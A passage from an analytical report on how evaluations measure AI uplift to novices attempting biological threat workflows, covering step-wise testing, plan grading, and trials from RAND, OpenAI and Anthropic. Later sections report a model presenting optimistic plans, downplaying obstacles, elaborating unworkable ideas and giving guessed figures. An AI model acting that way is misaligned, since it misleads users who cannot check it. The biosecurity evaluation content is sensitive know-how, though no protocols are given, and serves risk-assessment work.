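| Passed virus production, and so cell culture | 14 | 9 |
| Expected to pass all three if cloning and virus production were unrelated | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Passed all three | 4 | 5 |

Nine people completed the core tasks, but the calculation predicts about four. Of the 23 people who produced virus, 39% also succeeded at cloning, compared with 13% of those who did not. If the two tasks were unrelated within each group, nine or more people would pass both only about 0.4% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that people who passed one task were more likely to pass the other, even though plasmids were supplied, so failing at cloning could not spoil anyone's virus production.

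Dropouts explain only a little of this gap. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the calculation predicts 2.4 completions in the AI group and 2.0 in the internet group, which is still only about half the actual number. Differences in ability or persistence are a more likely cause. Statistical models that allowed for differences between participants predicted the trial's results much better than models that did not. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning also predicted success at cell culture, while previous biology experience did not.

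Too few people finished to compare how much the steps depend on each other in the two groups. The product rule predicts a risk ratio of 1.3 in favour of AI. The actual ratio was 0.79, but it is based on only nine people who finished. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%, which includes the product rule's prediction. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people succeeded in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

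### Retries

A person who fails a step can often try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of passing within k attempts is:

P(pass within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A step with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The Active Site pass rates already include retries. Cloning, virus production and RNA quantification each took a median of two attempts in both groups. Applying this calculation to those rates would count the retries twice.

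Retries help much less when every attempt fails for the same reason. In the cloning task, as Hong and colleagues found, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Repeating such a plan more carefully would not have helped. If a person has a chance c of starting with a sound plan, and a sound plan succeeds with probability s at each attempt, then:

P(pass within k attempts) = c × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ]

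More attempts cannot raise this above c unless the person changes the plan. The effect of AI over repeated attempts also depends on whether it improves planning or execution. Suppose c is 50% and s is 40%, so the chance of success is 20% on the first attempt and 46% over five. AI could raise the first figure to 28% either by making sound plans more common (70% instead of 50%) or by making each attempt with a sound plan more reliable (56% instead of 40%), and a test that allows only one attempt cannot distinguish between the two. Over five attempts, better planning raises the chance of success to 65%, which is 1.4 times the chance without AI, the same ratio as for one attempt. Better execution raises it to only 49%, a ratio of 1.07, because most people with a sound plan would have succeeded within five attempts without AI.

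Retries also take more work in a full attempt if a failure destroys earlier work. In a workflow of three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, someone who can repeat just the failed step needs an average of six step attempts to finish. Someone who must return to the beginning after every failure needs 14. If there is time for only eight step attempts, the first person has an 86% chance of finishing and the second has a 42% chance. Reference inputs put participants in the easier position, since the evaluator can replace whatever they ruin. In a related result from Kremer's model, when tasks follow one another, the most skilled workers end up at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more valuable work.

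Someone who notices a mistake early may not have to repeat anything. Swain and Guttmann calculate the chance of an uncorrected error by multiplying the chance of making it by the chance of failing to catch it. In one example, a technician has a 1% chance of leaving a backup generator disconnected and an inspector has a 10% chance of missing it, so the generator stays disconnected 0.1% of the time. By the same logic, five steps that each have a 20% error rate have a 33% chance of all succeeding if nobody catches errors, but 59% if people catch and correct half of them. An AI system that is good at spotting mistakes could therefore improve the chance of finishing even if people make just as many mistakes.

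### Alternative routes and many attempts

The product rule assumes that every step is necessary. Much of the economics of weak links makes the same assumption, and so does *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when it treats the hardest stage as a limit on the whole process. In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later model of economic development, a problem at one point can greatly reduce output provided that the inputs are complementary, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another.

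A workflow with substitutes works differently. If a person can try several independent routes with chances R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₘ, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₘ)

If two routes through a difficult step have independent chances of 20% and 30%, together they give a 44% chance of getting past it. An evaluation that allows only the 20% route understates the danger, and that route's pass rate is no longer an upper limit on the chance of finishing. Here positive dependence reduces the chance of success, as it did with the two valves. If the same misunderstanding ruins both routes, the second adds little. If a person has time for only one route, their chance depends on which they choose, and AI could raise or lower it by recommending one.

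The same formula applies to many people attempting the whole workflow. If each of N independent attempts has a chance P of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. With P at 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance and a hundred give 63%. If AI doubles P to 2%, those figures become 18% and 87%. The ratio of the chance with AI to the chance without it falls from nearly 2 at ten attempts to about 1.4 at a hundred, because a hundred attempts are already likely to produce at least one success without AI.

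The expected number of successes is N × P, which doubles in both cases. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one success assumes that they are. People who follow the same faulty advice from the same model may all fail, which makes the chance of any success much lower than the formula gives. AI can also raise N by persuading more people that an attempt is worth making. If it doubled the number of attempts and raised their success rate by a factor of 1.4, the expected number of successes would rise by a factor of 2.8. A trial that recruits a fixed number of people can measure only the change in their success rate.

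## What a separate step no longer asks of a novice

Some work in a workflow isn't part of any single step, such as choosing a route, getting materials, finding a place to work and deciding what to do when a product turns out badly. If an evaluator doesn't test this work, multiplying the step results won't account for it.

Suppose people pass all the separate steps at a rate of s₀ without AI and s₁ with it. Of the people who can pass the steps, a share q₀ could also do the omitted work without AI, and a share q₁ could do it with AI. The risk ratio for the full workflow is then:

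(s₁ × q₁) / (s₀ × q₀) = (s₁ / s₀) × (q₁ / q₀)

Step tests measure only s₁ / s₀. If AI raises success on the steps from 20% to 30%, that ratio is 1.5. If half of the people who succeed on the steps can also do the omitted work, with or without AI, 10% finish the workflow without AI and 15% finish with it. The ratio is still 1.5, but the gain falls from 10 percentage points to 5. If AI also raises success at the omitted work from 50% to 80%, 24% finish with AI and the ratio is 2.4. If AI instead lowers success at the omitted work to 30%, 9% finish with AI, slightly fewer than without it, even though AI helps with the steps.

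Testing the steps separately can remove seven demands on a novice, which usually makes success more likely. Whether the tests then understate or overstate uplift depends on how good AI is at the work left out.

| Demand removed | Effect on absolute success | Tests understate uplift if | Tests overstate uplift if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | Raises it, unless the test rules out an easier route | AI finds workable routes | AI recommends routes that fail |
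| Obtaining materials | Raises it, unless people could buy a finished part | AI helps people order correctly | AI leads people to order the wrong things |
| Setting up a workplace | Raises it, unless the equipment is unfamiliar | AI adapts plans to what is there | AI gives wrong instructions for that equipment |
| Scheduling | Raises it, unless the test allows too little time | AI saves time for later steps | AI encourages people to start too much at once |
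| Using one's own product | Raises it, unless the supplied one is scarce or unfamiliar | AI improves quality beyond the pass mark | AI introduces faults that surface later |
| Judging when it is good enough | Raises it, unless the judge is stricter than the next step requires | AI interprets results correctly | AI reassures people about a faulty product |
| Tracing a late failure | Raises it | AI points to the true cause | AI points to the wrong cause |

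### Route, materials and workplace

A bad choice of route wastes all the work that follows, and novices are poorly equipped to choose. Research on training gives some idea of how much they depend on guidance. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Institute, combined 135 comparisons between people given more and less freedom to explore a task while learning it. It measured the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Experienced trainees given more freedom performed better later (g = 0.34), but novices given more freedom performed much worse (g = −1.06).

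Choosing the route for participants therefore probably raises novices' success rate more than experts'. AI might provide the same guidance in a full attempt, in which case a step test leaves out the part where AI would help most. But the models often gave bad advice on this kind of choice in the Active Site trial's cloning task, which is a reason not to assume that AI would provide that guidance. A fixed route can also hide the benefit of AI showing people an easier way to the same result, because a test of the harder way measures their performance on steps they would never have attempted.

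Obtaining materials takes money and time, and some sellers check their customers. If those checks stop the same share of people with and without AI, they lower the chance of success in both groups but leave the risk ratio unchanged. The same reasoning doesn't cover ordering mistakes. These set participants in the Active Site trial back little, because the right materials were on the same inventory. Outside a trial, a mistake could mean paying for useless supplies and waiting for another delivery.

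A ready-made laboratory saves a novice from having to equip one, but it may contain machines that the novice has never seen. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which this caused trouble. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with speech and video often confused volunteers by telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to OpenAI's o1 model with its "deep research" mode, although users then complained that the long answers slowed them down. Equipment in a home-made workplace might be older and worse documented, which would make such errors more likely, but someone who had chosen and installed a machine would also be harder to mislead about it.

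### Time and imperfect products

Participants in the Active Site trial planned their own time, but only within fixed sessions, and Hong and colleagues barred them from studying the subject at home. In a real attempt, a determined person could read every evening and keep going after eight weeks, so these limits on time may have made success less likely. Other evaluations set a separate time limit for each step, so they don't measure whether time saved by AI on an early step helps with a later one.

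Supplied inputs also spare a novice the harder problem of a product that looks acceptable but is faulty. The final version of the Los Alamos pilot shows how this happens, because participants had to use their own results from each day on the next. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, using a piece of DNA that the team supplied. Five had only the internet, and five also had o1. Everyone could make two attempts, and an expert helped those who got stuck.

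Most of the failures came on day two. One of the four internet users who reached it passed on the first attempt, compared with three of the five AI users. Seven people eventually reached day three, and all seven passed. If the team had tested day three separately and supplied good material, everyone would probably have passed, and the test would have shown no uplift.

But passing day three did not guarantee a finished product. Four of five AI users and three of five internet users passed every daily check, but those checks mainly measured whether the bacteria were growing. Only a laboratory analysis at the end could detect the protein, and it found none in samples from one person in each group, leaving three confirmed successes among the AI users and two among the internet users. These two failures are enough to show that someone can pass every check and have nothing usable, but ten people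 are far too few to measure uplift. Because experts helped the participants, even the absolute success rates are too high for people working alone.

Novices can judge their work more easily when the evaluator provides a good measurement. In the Active Site cloning task, participants could send up to four samples of each plasmid a day for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours. They still had to compare the sequence with the target, but they could discover an error without failing at a later task. A person working outside a laboratory might have to pay for such a test, find another way to check, or continue without knowing whether the plasmid was correct.

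If a faulty product gets through, the later failure may reveal little about its cause. Suppose the fault is equally likely to lie in any of five earlier steps, and each takes a week to check. Someone who checks them in random order needs three weeks on average to find it. Good advice could cut this to one week, while advice that puts the true cause last would extend it to five. In a separate test with reliable inputs, the cause must lie in the step itself, so neither kind of advice has much effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes giving participants mislabelled samples or incomplete supplies to restore some of this difficulty.

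### What research on training can add

Neither laboratory study compared separate steps with a full attempt at the same workflow. The closest evidence comes from experiments on part-task training, in which people practise pieces of a job before combining them, and whole-task training, in which they practise the complete job from the start. Trainers want to know whether practising the parts prepares people for the whole job, while evaluators are interested in whether success on the parts predicts success on the whole. Both answers depend on how much the whole job requires beyond what the separate parts require.

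*Effects of task complexity and task organization on the relative efficiency* (Naylor and Briggs, 1963) describes an early experiment in which eight groups were trained to predict the next item in a sequence governed by probabilities. The experiment varied the task's complexity, whether its aspects depended on one another, and whether people practised the whole task or built it up part by part. Naylor and Briggs proposed that whole-task training is better for a highly integrated task, however complex it is, and that part-task training becomes better as complexity increases if the aspects are independent.

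Later experiments support the distinction but suggest that the average effect is modest. Plott and colleagues combined 65 comparisons from 22 studies that tested people on the whole task. People who had trained on the parts scored 13% lower on average than those who had trained on the whole, although the difference in standard deviations was close to zero (g = −0.06). Part-task training made no difference when the parts followed one another, but when people had to do the parts at the same time, those who had practised them separately scored 29% lower (g = −0.35), probably because they had never practised dividing their attention. They treated several results from the same study as independent, so the estimates are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests.

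Although most laboratory steps come one after another, the result for sequential parts is less reassuring for evaluators than it first seems, because it compares two ways of preparing for a whole task. People trained by either method could still find the whole much harder than its parts. Laboratory steps also overlap more than a list of them suggests. Participants in the Active Site trial often had to keep cells healthy while working on cloning, and in a full attempt, neglecting one for the other could ruin an input they needed later.

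Coordination seems to be a learnable skill. In variable-priority training, people practise the whole task but concentrate on different parts at different times. Plott and colleagues found that this improved later performance by 27% (g = 0.74). Goettl and Shute (1996) found that only some components of a computer-based spatial task mattered for performance on the whole, and that practising just those components worked as well as practising everything. An evaluation that tests many steps could therefore still be a poor guide to the workflow if it omits the few that matter most.

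Research on medical procedures is closer to laboratory work, but there is little of it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* (Sattelmayer, Elsig and colleagues, 2016) found three randomised trials of part and whole practice, with a total of 66 participants. In a trial of 28 medical students learning to attach a metal plate to an artificial bone, whole practice gave better results immediately afterwards. The other two trials, one on a similar task and one on a simulated artery procedure, found little difference. All three had a high risk of bias, and the review concludes that there is too little evidence to recommend either method.

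The benefits of whole practice may also depend on when researchers measure them. In *Better Retention of Skill Operating a Simulated Hydraulic Excavator*, people who had practised the controls separately were more productive after a two-week break than those who had practised the whole job. Together, these experiments don't establish a fixed amount by which an evaluator could discount step results, but they give reason to expect larger discrepancies where steps overlap or affect one another than where they are independent. Even these discrepancies probably understate the difficulty for unaided novices, because a novice starting from scratch has to find out what the parts are, which trainees usually already know.

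### Cognitive load

John Sweller's cognitive load theory offers an explanation for why connections between parts matter. People can think about only a few things at once, and a task becomes harder when they cannot deal with one element without considering the others, which Sweller calls element interactivity. A person can learn ten foreign words one at a time, but building a sentence from them is harder because the choice of each word can change the form of the rest. Experts cope because long practice lets them treat many elements as one familiar pattern, which novices cannot yet do.

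Splitting a workflow reduces interactivity because a novice working on a separate step doesn't have to think about how today's choice will affect next week's work. The theory therefore predicts that splitting makes the work easier for everyone but helps novices most. Training research gives this some support, since part-task training harmed experienced people (g = −0.93) more than novices (g = −0.25), as expected if experienced people needed the simplification less. But Plott and colleagues describe the evidence as modest, and when they compared the groups' scores as ratios, the loss was 16% for both.

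Their results for "training wheels" are more directly relevant. These are supports that prevent errors early in training, such as worked solutions or software that disables some functions. People trained with them later did 56% better on tasks similar to those they had practised, but 9% worse on more complex ones (g = −0.08, close to no difference). If the same pattern holds in laboratory work, success at a simplified step may be weak evidence that a novice can manage the complete project.

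Jeroen van Merriënboer's four-component instructional design model (4C/ID) starts from the same concern. Learners work on whole tasks from the beginning, starting with simple versions, and teachers gradually withdraw support. They practice parts separately mainly when a routine needs to become automatic. EdTech Books' *Designing Instruction for Complex Learning* explains that such approaches are used because teaching the parts separately gives people little chance to learn how to coordinate them. This argument is about teaching, but it also applies to testing, because a test that separates the steps doesn't show whether a novice can coordinate them.

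AI could reduce the load on a novice by keeping track of details the novice would otherwise have to remember. It could also increase the load, as the long answers did at Los Alamos. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues asked participants to rate their effort, frustration and performance. The two groups gave similar ratings, so AI did not make the work feel noticeably easier. But participants never had to connect one task's product to the next, so the ratings cannot show whether AI would make that part easier.

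### Tacit knowledge and organization

Studies of past weapons programmes suggest that groups with trained scientists and ample money can also fail at the work between steps. Much of this research concerns tacit knowledge, or know-how learned by doing. This includes individual skills, such as having a steady hand or spotting unhealthy cells, and a team's shared knowledge of whom to ask and which results to distrust.

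In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares the Soviet and American programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that their results depended heavily on management and on whether specialists could share what they knew, which secrecy often prevented. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel criticizes American threat assessments for concentrating on materials and technology while neglecting the skills and working relationships that make them usable.

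Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example outside a government. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes, drawing on interviews with imprisoned members. The cult had money, premises and members with scientific training, yet its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Danzig and colleagues found that its rigid hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes but distorted how members developed them and judged their progress. A test of individual laboratory steps would not have revealed these failures of scheduling and quality control.

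The same case also shows that organizational problems do not guarantee safety. Aum's chemical programme had the same leaders and many accidents, but it still produced the sarin that killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Not every attacker needs an organization, either. The FBI concluded that a single experienced US Army scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although that conclusion remains disputed. Someone like that would already have a workplace and years of practice, so leaving out the need to acquire them would distort an evaluation much less for such a person than for a novice.

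Tacit knowledge may also be less of a barrier than it was. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014), James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded this barrier, but warn that analysts who ignore what remains of it will misjudge the threat. The Active Site trial is consistent with some erosion, because novices did unexpectedly well at cell culture without a teacher. But participants worked alone, with email and messaging blocked, so the trial measured individual skill and could not show whether AI helps people recruit colleagues or run a team, or lets them do without one.

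### Two hypotheses about AI

One hypothesis is that AI helps most with planning and continuity. A model with a full record of a project could remind the user what comes next, flag a conflict between today's result and last week's, and suggest which step to repeat. If so, testing steps separately would understate uplift, because it leaves little room for this kind of help. The evidence so far is indirect. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI started more tasks and got further within them, which suggests that AI helped them organize unfamiliar work. Continuity also depends on the user, since a model can only flag conflicts between results that the user has recorded and shared with it.

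The other hypothesis is that novices follow bad advice without noticing and carry the error into later steps. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why models that do well on biology benchmarks helped so little in the laboratory. Novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask a better question, as experts can. The trial did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that many AI users were still using the wrong pieces of DNA in their final attempt at cloning. Testing each step separately misses the effect of such errors on later steps, so it could overstate uplift.

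The two hypotheses are compatible, and their combined effect depends on how often people catch errors. If a novice starts with a sound plan with probability a, and notices and corrects a bad one with probability c, then:

P(sound plan in the end) = a + (1 − a) × c

Suppose novices using the internet start with a sound plan half the time and catch half of their errors, because contradictory sources make them check. They end up with a sound plan 75% of the time. Now suppose AI raises the share of sound first plans to 70%, but its confident answers lead novices to catch only 10% of the errors. They end up with a sound plan 73% of the time, slightly less often than without AI, despite much better first plans. If they still caught half of the errors, the figure would be 85%.

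The evidence for uncaught errors comes from 2025 models. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that spoiled the cloning task, so fewer errors carry forward. This makes it more likely that testing steps separately understates uplift. But users might check less as the advice improves, so the remaining errors could affect more of the later steps. An evaluator could measure this by planting a fault in an early product and recording how often people find it with and without AI, and how much later work they have to repeat.

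## Complete plans on paper and how they are scored

Many participants in the Active Site trial failed at cloning because of choices they made at a computer. An evaluator can test such choices without a laboratory by asking people to write a plan for the whole workflow and having experts grade it. This takes hours or days instead of weeks. Nobody handles dangerous material, so the plan can cover a more dangerous workflow than a hands-on trial safely could.

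Writing a complete plan includes some of the work that tests of separate steps leave out. The participant has to choose a route, put the steps in order and make sure that each product suits the next step. But nobody carries out the plan, so a fatal error that would eventually make a laboratory experiment fail can go unnoticed. The grader has to find the error and decide how much it matters, so the results depend heavily on how graders turn errors into scores.

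### Two studies from January 2024

OpenAI and RAND, an American policy research organization, published early studies within a week of each other. OpenAI split the workflow into stages, and RAND asked for complete plans.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan, Liu et al., 2024) reports an OpenAI study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone completed written tasks covering five stages of a biological threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences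 were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Participants could answer each task independently, so the scores did not measure whether anyone could combine the answers into one workable plan. An average gain of 0.88 points could mean either that everyone gave slightly fuller answers or that a few people avoided a mistake that would have ruined the whole project.

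In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of three play attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an operational plan. In each of four scenarios, one team used only the internet and two others also had one of two AI models, which made 12 teams in all. Expert judges scored how likely each plan was to work, both biologically and as an operation. Scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount between plans written with and without AI, and were generally poor for both.

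RAND's judges could mark a plan down if its parts contradicted one another, which OpenAI's graders could not do. But collecting whole plans left RAND with a very small sample. It obtained 12 plans from 36 people, while OpenAI obtained about 500 answers from 100 people. RAND's main comparison was between four plans and eight, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. Low scores in every group also made a floor effect likely. Both studies tested models from 2023, and their findings about AI are long out of date.

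Later trials by Anthropic combined features of both designs. Each person wrote a whole plan, as in RAND's study, but received credit for its parts. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) that covered the key steps.

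### Eighteen ways for a protocol to fail

Developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners in April 2026, reports a trial that counted fatal errors separately from points. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus was difficult to produce, but scientists had already published a protocol for it.

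The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Six people worked with the internet alone. The other groups used either Claude Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a participant. For comparison, Anthropic included results from an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5, which had its own internet-only group of 11 people.

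| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Mean critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures, and every other participant's had at least four. Anthropic reports that people using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group.

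People using Mythos Preview averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than people using Opus 4.6, but this gap is harder to interpret. People using Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than people using the older Opus 4.5, which would be surprising if the counts depended only on model quality. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. If chance or an extra day can produce that difference, a similar cause may account for part of Mythos Preview's advantage.

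Counting failures still gave Anthropic more information than a pass-or-fail score would have. Every group had a success rate of zero, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no difference between them. It would also have been weak evidence that success was rare, because if one plan in ten were complete, a group of 12 would still produce none 28% of the time. Even the best protocol had two fatal errors, which makes it more believable that these biologists were some way from success.

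It is uncertain how far the protocols are from succeeding, because the number of critical failures does not translate directly into a chance of success. An average of 4.3 out of 18 means that the protocols avoided 76% of the possible failures. If each failure were equally likely and independent of the others, a protocol would avoid all 18 only 0.7% of the time. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as a notable result. On the same assumptions, a group averaging 1.8 would produce a complete protocol 15% of the time, so most of its protocols would still be certain to fail as written.

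Those assumptions are probably wrong, and the direction of the error depends on how the failures cluster. If the same people tend to avoid most of the failures, just as the same people tend to pass most steps, more than 15% of the plans could be flawless. If everyone misses the same two obscure points, no plan would be flawless, even though the average could be the same. In that case, a model that learned those two points would raise the success rate from zero to a high level while changing the average only slightly.

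The agent's protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by trained biologists using the same model, and each had three to five critical failures. Having a biologist work with the model therefore did not clearly improve the plan on this task, though five agent runs are too few to be sure.

### How a failing plan can earn a high score

The same system card reports much more impressive results on two long-form virology tasks, which test whether an AI agent can design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Mythos Preview received what Anthropic calls "end-to-end scores" of 0.81 and 0.94. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and 0.91.

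A score of 0.94 does not necessarily mean that the model completes the workflow 94% of the time. Suppose a test of written plans for the layer cake uses a rubric that gives 25 points to each of four parts. Plan A is detailed and almost entirely correct, but it loses five points for telling the baker to set the oven to 18°C instead of 180°C. Plan B is vague and wasteful, but following it would produce a cake.

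| Part of the plan | Points available | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients and quantities | 25 | 24 | 17 |
| Mixing | 25 | 24 | 18 |
| Baking | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Icing and assembly | 25 | 24 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 70 |
| Critical failures | | 1 | 0 |

Plan A scores 92% but will leave the baker with raw batter. Ten plans like it would average 92% and all fail. The problem comes from adding points together, which lets good marks for icing offset a bad mark for baking, even though good icing can't fix an unbaked cake. Giving the oven temperature more points would reduce the problem but not remove it. The score would follow the outcome only if any critical failure set it to zero, but that would discard everything else the grader had learned about the plan.

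Real scores probably behave similarly. Anthropic's text gives only the critical failures from the protocol trial, but *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card, gives average rubric scores read from the card's chart. They range from 27% for the internet-only group to 68% for the agent. If these figures are right, the agent's protocols earned about two-thirds of the points on average, though each contained at least three errors that would have ruined the work.

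Scoring may therefore explain part of the contrast between the protocol trial and the long-form tasks. The participants do not explain it, since the model had about as many critical failures working alone as it did with biologists. But the tasks also differed, and the long-form ones may have been easier. Comparing the two scoring methods fairly would require graders to apply both to the same answers.

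Partial credit is still useful because a flawed plan can be valuable to someone who is able to repair it. Anyone who has baked before will automatically correct 18°C to 180°C, so Plan A is better for them. If a plan contains four fatal errors, a user who has an independent 90% chance of catching and correcting each one ends up with a sound plan 66% of the time. With a 50% chance per error, the user succeeds 6% of the time, and with a 20% chance, almost never. The same document could therefore greatly help a specialist and be useless to a novice, so neither its points nor its critical failures measure the danger until the evaluator specifies who will use it.

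The number of critical failures can also make a plan look worse than it is, because it measures what would happen to somebody who followed the instructions exactly and learned nothing along the way. Some errors that are fatal on paper become obvious during the work. Others don't matter because the person switches to a different method for unrelated reasons. The biologists in Anthropic's trial still had several critical failures in their protocols after 16 hours, so they evidently did not catch them by reading, but some might have found them at the bench.

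### Asking experts whether the plan would work

A plan for something new has no published protocol to compare it with, so evaluators usually ask experts for an overall judgement. In the exercises for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists develop scenarios with the model and rate the results for feasibility and uplift. The feasibility scale ran from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a credible route that a motivated expert could follow without much change), and the uplift scale ran from 0 to 4.

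Most of the specialists reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. Anthropic gave this little weight, because experts can write credible plans without AI, and relied mainly on the uplift ratings. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. A finished plan can therefore score high even when the model provided only modest uplift.

Ten biologists with doctorates but no weapons background also wrote plans with the model, again in up to 16 hours. Outside experts found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged that none was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The experts also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on an idea that could not work instead of saying so. A decoupled test could easily miss this weakness, because the evaluator normally chooses the task for each step and rarely chooses an impossible one.

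These uplift ratings require experts to imagine how the plan would have turned out without AI, which a control group would show directly. Experts can also disagree widely. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, two chemistry specialists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero.

### Later models

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does not list a new protocol trial, so it gives no later count of critical failures to compare with 4.3. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long-form virology tasks. The second score is below the 0.94 that Mythos Preview achieved five months earlier, although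 Anthropic describes the newer model as generally more capable than its predecessors. Differences of this size near the top of the scale evidently don't rank models reliably.

Another test in the same card, a design task, separates partial from complete success more clearly. The model had to satisfy five criteria for each of ten targets. Mythos 5.1 achieved maximum performance on two of the criteria. The other three concerned whether the parts of the design worked together as intended. The model met all five criteria only once, for one target.

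A model's average score across criteria can be much higher than the share of its designs that meet every criterion. Suppose a model always meets two of five criteria and meets each of the other three 46% of the time, independently. Its average score is 68%, but only about 10% of its designs meet all five criteria. An evaluator who reported only the average would give the impression that the model mostly succeeds, when it rarely produces a complete design.

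Anthropic has doubts about this test because the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not, and the company intends to stop using it. Wrongful rejections lower an all-or-nothing score more than an average. If the grader wrongly fails an otherwise perfect design on one of five criteria, the design's average falls by 20%, but its all-or-nothing score falls to zero. The result of one target in ten is therefore good evidence that the model can meet individual criteria and still fail on the whole design, but only weak evidence of how often its designs would work in reality.

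The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until a user objected, then readily revised the plans. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. According to Anthropic, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught errors more often, while users who lacked that knowledge carried the errors forward. This supports the hypothesis that novices follow bad advice into later steps, and extends it to a model more than a year newer than those in the Active Site trial, although the evidence comes from red-teaming rather than a controlled comparison.

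In those exercises, plans that specialists developed with the model were largely feasible by the specialists' own ratings. Anthropic's STEM fellows, who tried a similar task under similar instructions, produced plans that were only marginally feasible, mainly because of gaps in the protocols and practical arrangements. The model criticized some of the fellows' weak ideas, but the fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

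A third exercise suggests that AI can make up for much of this difference, at least on paper. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled with language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Specialists in plant disease led two of the teams, and general microbiologists led three. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic concludes that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That conclusion is tentative because there were only five teams, and it assumes that the graders would have noticed the differences that matter. The specialists did notice that two parts of the approach conflicted, which the model had not mentioned, and a flaw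 of that sort might become important only when someone carried out the plan.

The most recent models have not changed these findings much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical evaluations and did not improve on several of its weaknesses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from a further exercise in which teams wrote reports with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5.

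So the model's estimated contribution nearly doubled while the best plans remained poor. This could happen if AI mostly speeds up reading and analysis, and the plans fail on judgement. The card, as thezvi quotes it, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research with only a superficial connection to the problem. An evaluator would see rapid progress towards danger by measuring only time saved, but almost none by measuring only feasibility.

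### Novices working at a computer

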